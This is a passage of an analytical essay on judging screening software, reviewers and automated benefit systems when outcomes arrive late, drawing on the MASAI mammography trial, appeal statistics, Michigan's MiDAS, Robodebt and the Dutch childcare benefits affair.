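A smaller percentage fall in deaths than in late-stage cancers does not by itself disqualify late stage as a surrogate for death. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated breast screening trials with twice as many early cancers as late ones, and assumed that 40% of late-stage and 10% of early-stage patients die. With 100 late and 200 early cancers, there are 40 + 20 = 60 deaths. If screening catches 15 of the late cancers early, there are 34 + 21.5 = 55.5 deaths. Late-stage cancers fall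 by 15% and deaths by only 7.5%, even though the whole benefit comes from diagnosing cancers at an earlier stage.

The simulation also casts doubt on correlation as a test of a surrogate. For breast cancer, the average correlation was 0.58 when earlier diagnosis saved lives and still 0.32 when it saved nobody. For liver cancer, the figures were 0.60 and 0.58. Chance produces this pattern because a screened group that happens to include fewer women with aggressive tumours will have fewer late-stage cancers and fewer deaths, whatever screening does. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy all worked on the meta-analysis by Rebolj and colleagues, and now think further analyses of that kind are unlikely to be useful.

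Two Chinese trials of liver cancer screening show the risk of using early outcomes in place of late ones. In Qidong, there were 46% fewer late-stage cancers with repeated testing, but deaths were practically unchanged (ratio 1.01). In Shanghai, there were 47% fewer late-stage cancers and 37% fewer deaths. An evaluator who saw only the stage results would have expected the two programmes to save about the same proportion of lives.

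### Interval cancers as a surrogate for deaths

The interval cancer rate is known later than the detection rate, but it is also a surrogate for deaths, and it is harder to validate than cancer stage. Most of the trials that counted deaths compared screening with no screening, and a woman who is never screened cannot have an interval cancer, so those trials cannot show whether a screening procedure with fewer interval cancers also saves more lives.

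There is good reason to expect a connection, because interval cancers tend to grow fast, and finding one of them earlier probably matters more than finding an extra slow-growing tumour. But the count doesn't distinguish a 9-millimetre lump from a tumour that has spread. Gommers and colleagues therefore also report size. In MASAI, 38 interval cancers in the AI group and 48 in the standard group were at least stage T2, which normally means larger than two centimetres. That is 21% fewer in the AI group, consistent with the overall result, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

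### First missed payments and early arrests

A lender can validate its surrogates without a trial, because its records of old loans include both the early payments and the eventual defaults. The Irish study of behavioural scoring found that payment histories forecast the next six months better than they forecast longer periods. A missed first instalment may indicate fraud or a loan that was never affordable, but it cannot predict a job loss in month 20 or a shock such as the pandemic.

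Forecasting from arrests in the first months after release has a similar weakness. In the Ministry of Justice's figures, a three-month count catches just over a third of the people who reoffend within two years. Multiplying the early count by a fixed factor seems an easy remedy. Technology companies do this with their own early results, and *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) calls such a forecast an "autosurrogate". The ministry's figures for robbery show the danger:

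| | Three months | One year | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 13.7% | 28.6% | 52.0% |
| Robbery, forecast from three months | – | 21% | 38% |
| Robbery, observed | 9.9% | 30.7% | 72.6% |

The forecasts multiply the early robbery rate by the growth seen among all adults. The seven-year forecast is about half the true figure. An evaluator who knew that the type of offence mattered could avoid this error by including it among the background characteristics *x* in a surrogate index. An algorithm that led officers to closely supervise different kinds of offenders could create new errors of the same type.

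### What MASAI's first result would have predicted

In MASAI, screening with AI found 76 more cancers (29%) and was followed by 11 fewer interval cancers (12%). Predicting the second result from the first would have meant assuming how many of the 76 extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years.

| Assumption about the extra cancers | Interval cancers forecast in the AI group |
|---|---|
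| All would have surfaced within two years | 17 (82% fewer) |
| Only the 21 more aggressive ones would have surfaced | 72 (23% fewer) |
| None would have surfaced, as in the two-year Danish comparison | 93 (no change) |
| **Observed** | 82 (12% fewer) |

Chance alone could easily move a count of 82 to anywhere between about 64 and 100, so only the last two forecasts fit. The second relies on an assumption about tumour subtypes, which is easier to choose now that the interval cancers are known. According to *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), a good surrogate should at least predict the direction of the effect correctly. The detection rate probably met that standard in MASAI, but alone it would have given almost no idea of the effect's size.

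Waiting for deaths would not settle the question either. If a fifth of the patients die of their cancer, as in the simulation by Sasieni and colleagues, the standard group's 355 cancers would lead to about 71 deaths. If the AI group also had 71 deaths, the confidence interval for the ratio of deaths between the groups would run from 0.72 to 1.39. The trial would probably not detect a reduction in breast cancer deaths unless it was larger than a quarter.

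### Acting early and checking later

The same problem affects most trials, and it is the strongest argument for surrogates. In Sasieni and colleagues' simulated breast trials, counting late-stage cancers detected a real benefit 74% of the time, while counting deaths detected it 24% of the time. Trials large enough to detect a benefit by counting deaths are slow and expensive. The American trial of lung scans needed more than 50,000 people and over seven years, according to *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*. People go without a procedure that may work while they wait for the results.

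The case for waiting for late outcomes is stronger when a wrong decision would do more damage before anyone noticed. A bank can quickly switch off a faulty scoring model, although it still has to collect the bad loans, whereas an operation on a harmless tumour cannot be undone. Adopting a system early also tends to remove the comparison group needed to check it later.

Many evaluators now prefer to act on the surrogate and keep following the late outcome. The trial of the multi-cancer blood test was designed to report late-stage cancers first and deaths two years later. Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues (2025) modelled that trial in *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* and estimated that late-stage cancers might fall by 6% to 23% over three years, and deaths by 6% to 9% over five. On those estimates, even a large difference in late-stage cancers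 would be a poor guide to the size of the difference in deaths.

Sasieni and colleagues propose checks before, during and after such a trial. Before it, researchers use registries to confirm that patients diagnosed early survive much better than those diagnosed late, for example that their five-year risk of dying is at least 30 percentage points lower, and that at least half of deaths come from late-stage cancers. Sasieni and colleagues admit that these thresholds are arbitrary. If the trial then shows fewer late-stage cancers at an acceptable cost, a pilot programme starts while the trial's follow-up continues. In the pilot, researchers compare survival at the same cancer stage among women with screen-detected cancers, women with interval cancers and unscreened women. For AI mammography, it would also be useful to compare cancers that only the software marked with cancers that radiologists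 found unaided.

Companies can find out sooner whether early data predict late outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early data to forecast a policy's effect on a company's revenue over 18 months, then compared the forecast with actual revenue. From the second month on, the forecasts were indistinguishable from the final result. Policies tuned to revenue in the first one to six months, without forecasting later revenue, did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

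A hospital that adopted AI reading because of MASAI's results could record how many interval cancers it expected and compare that with the actual count two years later. But at MASAI's rates, a hospital that screens 10,000 women would expect about 16 interval cancers with AI and 18 without, and chance could easily change either number by eight. The check would work only if many hospitals pooled their counts and some kept reading without AI until the results were in.

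## Appeals, complaints and court reversals

Cancer registries usually record tumours that radiologists overlooked, and lenders record missed instalments. There is no comparable outcome to record when a health insurer decides that a patient doesn't need a scan, or when a benefits office concludes that a claimant lied about her wages. Often the only later evidence that such a decision was wrong is its reversal by a second decision-maker, such as a tribunal, a court or a complaints team.

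A reversal is another judgement, and it may be wrong. The second decision-maker may also have read an ambiguous rule differently or seen new evidence, such as a payslip the applicant found after the refusal. A reversal is evidence against the reviewer only if the original file justified the opposite decision, and appeal statistics seldom separate these cases from the rest.

### What 8,000 reversals prove

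Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 applications, 10% of the applicants appeal, and the appeal body reverses 80% of the refusals it examines. It has then found 8,000 wrong refusals and confirmed 2,000. Nobody has looked again at the other 90,000. If the appeal body is always right, the agency's error rate is at least 8%, and it could be as high as 98%. In general,

error rate = *a* · *r* + (1 − *a*) · *x*

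where *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *r* is the reversal rate, and *x* is the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. Appeal records give *a* and *r* but not *x*. Setting *x* to 80% as well would assume that people appeal at random. If *x* is 5%, the agency's error rate is 12.5%.

People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, which should make *x* lower than *r*. But an appeal takes time, documents and some confidence, and people have to know about the decision. In Michigan, people accused of unemployment fraud had 30 days to contest the finding, and Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General had found that many never received a notice. Some Australians who got debt letters from the welfare agency could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission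 report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Wrong decisions against such people remain among the decisions that were never appealed.

Appeals and complaints almost never reveal errors in a person's favour, because someone who receives a benefit by mistake has no reason to complain. A caseworker who approves every application will never have a decision reversed on appeal. Appeals data also has a gap much like the selective labels problem, since the decision determines who can contest it.

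### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

About 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, have private Medicare Advantage plans instead of the government's traditional Medicare. For many costly services, their doctors must first get the insurer's approval. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of these requests (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals appealed. The last column below multiplies the appeal rate by the overturn rate. The rows for traditional Medicare are from 2022, the latest year with comparable appeals data.

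| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all insurers | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, Kaiser only | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

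Among the three traditional Medicare services, medical equipment had by far the highest reversal rate but the smallest share of refusals found to be wrong. Perhaps only people with a very strong case bother to appeal over equipment. The figures are not enough to rank the services by true error rate, because nobody has re-examined the refusals that people did not appeal.

KFF also points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the required documents. Centene, one of the largest insurers, refused 12.3% of requests and reversed 95.5% of the refusals that people appealed. It may have refused a great deal of necessary care, or it may have refused incomplete requests and approved them once the paperwork arrived, but patients had to wait in both cases.

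Insurers use artificial intelligence to review some requests, but they report only contract totals to the government. An evaluator therefore cannot tell how many of the reversed refusals software had recommended, so the 80.7% figure is not evidence about the accuracy of any algorithm. The government is collecting more detailed data by plan and type of service in a pilot this year and expects to require it from all plans in 2027, but that data would still not separate the work of software from that of staff.

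Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose refusals are overturned too often. An insurer could respond by refusing less often. It could also reject more appeals, because the first appeal goes to the insurer itself.

### Content moderation in the European Union

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, lets users contest decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. They can complain to the platform, and they can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national authority. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in the law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30%.

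In most of these reversals, a platform revises its own decision about whether a post broke its rules. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* cites the European Commission's finding that platforms took 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their terms and conditions, rather than in response to reports of illegal content.

The independent bodies handle far fewer cases, a little over 1,800 in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. From April 2025 to March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). This is about twice the 30% rate at which platforms reverse their own decisions, but the body only sees disputes that the platform has not already settled in the user's favour.

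Its figures also include errors of leniency, because a person who thinks a post is harmful can contest a decision to leave it up. The body disagreed with the platform in 63% of those cases, compared with 52% of cases about removed content. But appeals still don't reveal harmful posts that nobody reports, just as they don't reveal undeserved benefits.

The 59% covers only cases "where it could review the content", and the platform holds that content and may not hand it over. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, identify platforms' participation and information-sharing as limits on the whole system. Two of the writers work for User Rights, a dispute body with an interest in better cooperation, but the point is plausible. If platforms withhold the posts they are least able to defend, the true rate of disagreement is higher than 59%.

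Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. Most of the increase probably came from more users hearing about the service, since moderation is unlikely to have become that much worse in eleven months.

The totals combine decisions by software with decisions by human moderators. But the Act requires platforms to tell a user whether they used automated means to reach a decision, so platforms have the information needed to calculate a reversal rate for each kind of decision.

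### Michigan's fraud findings

Governments occasionally re-examine cases whether or not anyone appealed, which gives an estimate of *x*. The clearest example is from Michigan, where an automated system called MiDAS issued findings of unemployment fraud from October 2013 to August 2015.

Averaging caused much of the trouble. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. His employer reports only the quarterly total. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have been working while he claimed benefits.

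The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process as a chain of automated steps. MiDAS flagged a case, generated a questionnaire, reached a determination by following logic trees, produced the notice and started collecting the money. Staff could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but in most cases did not.

Michigan Public (2015) reported as early as July of that year that the agency had established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average, and quoted a claimants' advocate who called the system "robo-fraud". Appeals could have confirmed the problem quickly, but Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, described a backlog of 23,000. In 2016 the Auditor General found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the first partial review of the automated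 cases, in December 2016, found that 93% of those it examined were wrong.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the full results in August 2017, nearly four years after the system started, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had re-examined 62,784 fraud cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Reversed on re-examination |
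|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Only 4,955 other fraud cases had gone through appeals. If 92% of those findings were also reversed, as the Auditor General's figure suggests, appeals alone had shown about 7% of all fraud findings to be wrong. The re-examination raised the share known to be wrong to about 72%, ten times the lower bound from appeals. The 92% reversal rate was too high for people who had not appealed. It was still a much better estimate than the lower bound in this case, but only because the system was wrong so often.

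In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that came before them. This was less than half the rate for fraud findings, so the overall rate alone would have hidden the problem.

Many errors remained even when investigators were involved. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much they helped, because the computer chose which cases to refer to them, and those may have been the stronger ones. The agency also counted a case as an error if the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. Most of the reversals were of this kind. In these cases the overpayment was real, but the accusation of fraud and the penalty, which could be four times the overpayment, were wrong.

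The state refunded more than $20.8 million after the reviews. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a court gave final approval to the class action settlement in January 2024. That was more than ten years after the first automated findings.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made a similar mistake in its Robodebt scheme, which looked for overpaid welfare benefits going back to 2010–11. The scheme estimated people's earnings for each fortnight by averaging their annual income. A student who worked full-time all summer and claimed benefits during term could seem to have under-reported her earnings for months. Staff had previously checked many such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, much of that work fell to the recipient, who had to prove the estimate wrong.

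People who did contest their debts often won. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the royal commission that later investigated the scheme counted 431 decisions, the earliest from 2016, in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. It counted 114 in which the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances, so the reversal rate was about 79%. The scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it until November 2019 despite such decisions, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts.

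The Australian legal magazine LSJ reported that the government agreed to reimburse roughly 430,000 debts. The 545 tribunal decisions amount to about one for every 800 of those debts. An official who looked only at the share of debts that the tribunal had rejected would have put the scheme's error rate at 0.1%.

The tribunal's reasons were far more informative than its numbers. A ruling that rejects a debt because the claimant found an old payslip is little evidence about anyone else's debt, but a ruling that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight applies to every debt based on averaging alone. A few dozen rulings of the second kind in 2016 should have been enough to halt the scheme and check the method. First-tier welfare rulings were not public, so outsiders could not easily see the pattern, but the department received every one.

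The government never re-examined the debts individually. In 2020 it settled the class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The 430,000 is therefore a count of debts without a sound legal basis, and some of the people charged may have been overpaid.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

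In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as careless or fraudulent and ordered many to repay their whole childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk score to select applications for officials to check by hand, but the officials got no explanation of why a score was high. In 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped in 2014, and called their treatment disproportionately harsh.

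Court appeals gave little warning here. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's reading of the law, under which parents could lose the entire allowance over a small gap in their paperwork. Many parents who appealed therefore lost. An evaluator relying on those rulings would have counted the officials' decisions as correct, then had to count similar decisions as errors once the court changed its position.

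The government then invited parents to apply for compensation. By the end of 2025, 69,577 had applied and officials had recognised 43,753 as wronged, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). These applicants also selected themselves, and because recognition brings at least €30,000, some who had not been wronged had a financial incentive to apply.

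Re-examination had two stages, a quick first test and then a full assessment in which an official reviewed each year's records and listened to the parent's account. About 14,740 parents, a third of the final total, were recognised as wronged only at the full assessment. Another 5,286 gave up after failing the first test. Roughly four in ten of those who failed it and continued were recognised. At the same rate, about 2,200 of the 5,286 would also have been wronged, but those who gave up may have had weaker cases or been more exhausted.

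Reversal rates within the scheme varied greatly with who reviewed the decision. An independent committee that checked planned rejections disagreed with the officials in just over 3% of cases in 2025. Officials accepted, at least in part, 37% of parents' formal objections that ended in a decision. Nearly half of completed objections ended without a decision, often because the two sides had signed a settlement. The 37% excludes these cases, even those where parents got what they wanted.

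In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Sandra Palmen, the responsible state secretary, rejected this in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Part of the dispute concerns parents whose allowance the authority had stopped because they supposedly never answered its letters. Palmen argues that the postal records prove only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. She could not say how many parents the government had compensated on this ground, because officials had never recorded it separately. She also refused to repeat the assessments, so nobody will count any decisions that were too generous.

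The 43,753 also cannot be divided between the algorithm and the officials. Individual bias, one of the grounds for compensation, has five criteria, including stopping the allowance without an individual assessment and asking for too many documents. All five concern how officials treated the parent, not whether the risk score had selected her.

### Getting more out of appeals

Michigan could compare computer-only findings with investigators' findings because it knew who had handled each case. An agency that wants to judge both its algorithm and its reviewers needs to record, on the day of each decision, the algorithm's recommendation, the software version, what the reviewer saw and what she did. When a refusal is later reversed, the agency can then tell whether the reviewer had followed the algorithm or overruled it.

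It also needs the reason for each reversal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published a breakdown of 6,872 reversals by reason when it was halfway through its review of cases with some staff involvement.

| Reason for the reversal | Share |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% |
| Information reached the file after the decision | 7.5% |
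| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| The hearing system sent the case back | 0.5% |

This list shows managers that one change to the method could remove most of the errors, and that better contact with claimants might prevent many of the rest. At least 22.5% of the reversals depended on evidence that the original decision-maker did not have, so they are weak grounds for blaming her unless she should have asked for it.

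The success rate of appeals can mislead while many are still open, just as a default rate can mislead when loans are too new to have defaulted. By the end of 2025, Dutch parents had filed 19,903 objections and officials had completed 11,200. If straightforward cases finish first, the success rate among completed objections will change as the harder ones follow. Grouping refusals by date, as lenders group loans by when they were issued, avoids this problem once nearly all the appeals in a group have ended.

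Even perfect appeal records leave *x* unknown. The cheapest way to estimate it is to decide a random sample of unappealed cases again. Suppose the agency with 100,000 refusals draws 400 of the 90,000 uncontested ones, and experienced staff find 60 of them (15%) wrong. The estimated overall error rate is then 8% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%. Allowing for chance in the draw, the range is about 18% to 25%, compared with 8% to 98% without the sample.

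If reviewers had overruled the algorithm in only 5% of the refusals, a sample of 400 would contain about 20 such cases, too few to judge the overrides. The agency could instead draw 200 overrides and 200 agreements and weight the results to match the true proportions of each.

People who re-decide a case should not know the original decision. They should judge the file as it stood on the day of that decision before they look at later documents, just as a panel reviewing interval cancers should judge the old images before seeing the diagnostic ones. Two people should independently re-decide some of the files. If they disagree on 10% of these, an original reviewer whose decisions they reverse 10% of the time may be no worse than they are.

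Approvals need a separate sample because nobody appeals them. Staff may be reluctant to look for mistakes if finding one means taking money back from somebody who did nothing wrong, so the agency should promise beforehand that the check will not change anyone's payments. Dutch parents have already been promised that they can keep their compensation. Reassessing a few hundred of them at random could test NRC's claim with a fraction of the work that Palmen ruled out, though it would still distress some of the families chosen.

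## What late outcomes can teach about individual reviewers

Re-deciding a random sample of cases shows how often an office makes mistakes, but managers also want to know which of their radiologists, judges or caseworkers make them. Late outcomes are much weaker evidence about individual reviewers because each reviewer has so few of them.

Suppose a radiologist reads mammograms from 5,000 women a year, and 1.76 per 1,000 of them later have an interval cancer, the rate in MASAI's standard group. That is about 9 women a year. If 31% of these cancers are potential misses, as in the Swiss review, she has about 3 potential misses a year. A count of 3 is consistent with any long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8 a year (the 95% Poisson interval, which allows for chance in counts of rare events). One year's record therefore cannot distinguish an excellent reader from one who misses several times as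 many cancers.

Some programmes would supply even less evidence. *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* covers 1.5 million mammograms and reports 1.1 interval cancers per 1,000. Radiologists classed 23% of the interval cancers they reviewed as false negatives. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* gives 20–25% as the range in most studies. At those rates, someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have little more than one miss a year.

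### How long it takes to identify a poor reader

Suppose the average radiologist has 3 potential misses a year, and a supervisor wants to find radiologists with twice as many. She needs a cutoff that few average radiologists will reach by chance. After four years, or 20,000 mammograms, a cutoff of 20 potential misses works fairly well.

| Radiologist's true miss rate | Expected misses in four years | Chance of 20 or more |
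|---|---|---|
| Average | 12 | 2% |
| 50% above average | 18 | 35% |
| Twice the average | 24 | 82% |

A supervisor would need about 13 years of mammograms to find four in five of the readers whose rate is 50% above average. Comparing two radiologists takes longer than comparing one with a known average, because chance affects both counts. If one misses twice as many cancers as the other, the supervisor needs nearly eight years of mammograms from each.

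The supervisor must then wait two years after the last of the 20,000 mammograms for interval cancers to surface, and perhaps another year for registration, linkage and expert review. The result arrives seven years after the first reading, when the average reading is five years old. A higher reading volume shortens only the time needed to reach 20,000 mammograms. Radiologists in the Amsterdam region read over 12,000 a year, according to *The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) in the Dutch breast cancer screening programme*, so they reach 20,000 in 20 months, but a result would still take more than four and a half years.

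A shorter follow-up window would lose most of the evidence. In *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, only 76 of the 235 false negatives surfaced within 12 months. A programme can add cases by reviewing the previous mammograms of women whose cancers it found at a later screen, as the European guidelines recommend. This would roughly triple the number of cases in the same study, which has 3,547 cancers found in women who had attended before and 1,653 interval cancers. But many of these added tumours were probably invisible at the previous screen, and missing them did less harm because they grew slowly enough to be found at the next screen.

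Loan officers are easier to judge. If an officer approves 1,000 loans a year and 50 default, the Poisson interval runs from 37 to 66, so a colleague with twice as many defaults would stand out after one year of lending. This comparison works only if the two officers receive similar applications, and it leaves out the applicants they refused.

### Software that changes during the wait

Most versions of medical software last less than seven years. ScreenPoint Medical, the Dutch maker of Transpara, unveiled version 1.6 in 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint shows updated Transpara at RSNA 2019* (2019). MASAI tested version 1.7, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Two-year follow-up of its last participants ended in December 2024, the same month version 2.1 became available to clinics. The interval cancer result for version 1.7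 appeared in early 2026, about a year after version 2.1 was released.

Larsen and colleagues ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% with the old version to 93.5% with the new one, while the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The new version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, up from 774.

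Some of what a radiologist learned from the old version would still hold. About 5.5% of women with the top score had a screen-detected cancer under either version, so the radiologist would still be right to think that most top scores are false alarms. Larsen and colleagues suggest that software may be able to flag at most 33% to 44.5% of interval cancers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*. If so, evidence about the total number of interval cancers would go out of date more slowly than evidence about individual cases, nearly a quarter of which moved into or out of the top score.

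Other lessons would be out of date. In Copenhagen, the cancers that radiologists caught after a low-risk rating were all new or changed since the previous mammogram, which the software could not consult. Version 2.1 can optionally compare a suspicious area with up to three earlier mammograms, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *Transpara Announces New FDA Clearance at RSNA 2024* (2024). If a clinic turns this option on, a radiologist with an excellent record of overruling the software in such cases may have few of these cancers left to catch.

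Clinics also change their thresholds, as the two English services did before any interval cancers had appeared. Radiologists change too, and if MASAI's readers did learn to trust the software during the trial, a record from their first year reflects habits they no longer had in the second.

### Feedback and expertise

The delay also limits what reviewers can learn from their own mistakes. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, in which people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgements, from "wicked" ones, in which feedback is late, missing or misleading. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who held opposing views of expert intuition, concluded in a joint 2009 paper that it should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

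Mammography gives radiologists prompt feedback on only one kind of error. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman, further tests reveal the false alarm within weeks. But a radiologist who clears a woman with cancer may not find out until thousands of mammograms later, if ever. This feedback should teach radiologists to avoid false alarms much better than it teaches them to avoid misses.

*Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* found that, among 21 radiologists, those who obtained feedback had higher odds of correctly clearing a healthy woman (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.85). Their odds of recognising a cancer were about the same as the others' (odds ratio 0.98), but the confidence interval for this estimate runs from 0.43 to 2.27, so feedback could have helped or harmed a great deal. The study was observational,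 and radiologists who obtain feedback may be more careful to begin with.

Some programmes show radiologists their own missed cancers. BreastScreen Australia sends its readers the results of all biopsies every month, and every three months an individual report with the number of cancers they found and missed. The radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* valued this feedback, but interviews cannot show whether it made them more accurate. If the quarterly reports counted only interval cancers, a radiologist with 3 potential misses a year would see no misses in about half of her reports.

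Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in an abstract from the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, examined 85 instances in which one of nine readers had cleared a woman who was later diagnosed with an interval cancer, and then reviewed the same images. In 53 instances the reader now wanted to recall her, though hindsight may explain much of this change. In the other 32 the reader cleared her again, although more than one colleague would have recalled her. The study compared readings of old images only, so it doesn't show whether the review changed how the nine read new ones.

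The 32 instances suggest that showing a radiologist her missed cancer is sometimes not enough. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* separates misperception, where the radiologist never noticed the sign, from misinterpretation, where she noticed it and thought it harmless. A mark from the software might help with misperception. To reduce misinterpretation, she needs practice on many similar cases with known results, which she cannot get from 3 misses a year.

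### The mathematics of learning under delay

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much delay can increase the regret of an algorithm that learns from its own decisions. Regret is the reward the best fixed rule would have earned minus the reward the algorithm earned. The increase depends on whether conditions stay the same over time.

In a stable world, the results of each option always follow the same probabilities. The expected regret is then at most

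R₀ + the sum over all options of Δᵢ · Gᵢ

R₀ is the expected regret of the same algorithm without delay. Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best option, on average per decision. Gᵢ is the expected largest number of decisions for option *i* awaiting feedback at any one time. If delays have an upper limit, the added sum stops growing, however long the algorithm runs.

In a changing world, the results can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner. The expected regret is then at most

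(G + 1) · f(*n* / (G + 1))

Here *n* is the number of decisions, f(*n*) is the most regret the algorithm can have after *n* decisions without delay, and G is the expected largest number of decisions waiting for feedback at once, across all options. Delay now multiplies the regret, and for the many algorithms whose f grows with the square root of *n*, the multiplier is √(G + 1).

Suppose a learner reads 5,000 mammograms a year and gets feedback after three years, so 15,000 readings are waiting for feedback at any time. It must choose between two rules for recalling women, one of which causes one more error per 1,000 readings than the other. The delay causes at most 0.001 × 15,000 = 15 extra errors over an entire career if conditions are stable, but it multiplies the maximum loss by about 122 if they change.

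The difference arises because in a stable world an outcome from three years ago is as informative as a new one. The algorithm can store late results and use them in any order, so the delay adds only the losses from mistakes made while waiting. For a changing world, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the algorithm, and each copy makes a new decision only after it receives the result of its last one. The example needs 15,001 copies, so in ten years each would decide only three or four cases.

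Both formulas are upper limits, so another algorithm might do better. Joulani and colleagues had proof that the multiplication is unavoidable, but only for a learner that finds out how every option would have turned out, not just the one it chose. The stable-world result also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. In screening they are related, because finding a cancer takes less time than confirming that there is none.

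AI screening falls between the two cases because the software stays the same for a few years and then changes. If each update starts a new stable period, the fixed loss recurs each time. If updates come faster than outcomes, the clinic gets feedback on each version only after replacing it.

### What old audits can justify now

Managers have to decide how much to rely on an algorithm or a reviewer before they have up-to-date evidence. Deng (2026) examines this problem for payments in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* A fraud model scores each payment, and the bank must decide which ones to approve or block automatically and which to send to an analyst. Analysts also audit a random sample of the automatic decisions, but the results arrive late.

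Deng first proves that old results and current scores cannot guarantee anything about today's payments by themselves. One can always describe two worlds with identical records up to now, one in which none of today's automatic decisions are wrong and one in which all of them are. The bank therefore has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change. It may automate a group of payments if

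U + L · A ≤ α

where U is the highest error rate that fits the audit results after allowing for chance, L is the assumed maximum change in the error rate per day, A is the average age of the audits in days, and α is the highest error rate the bank will accept.

In Deng's illustration, 6,643 audits averaging 15 days old had found 85 frauds among low-scoring payments. Allowing for chance, the fraud rate could be as high as 1.906%, just below the 2% limit, so the bank could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. That left only 0.094 percentage points to cover any rise in the fraud rate since the audits. If the bank believed the rate could rise by more than about 0.006 points a day, the audits would not have justified approving these payments automatically.

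The same rule is far stricter for a radiologist. Suppose a programme wants to be sure that her rate of potential misses is below 0.12%, twice the average. If her evidence is five years old on average and shows a rate of 0.06%, the rule allows a change of only 0.012 percentage points a year, a fifth of the average rate, even ignoring chance. A software update could easily change her rate by more than that.

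Audits also take up analysts' time, which automation is meant to save. With results delayed by three days, auditing 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of online payments left analysts checking 27.0%, 23.2%, 29.5% and 37.6% of all payments, respectively. With few audits, the bank could not justify automating much, and with many, audits made up most of the checking. Deng simulated both the audits and the delays on public datasets, so the figures illustrate the trade-off but do not measure a real bank's savings. L remains a policy choice that no data can establish.

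### When the auditors fall behind

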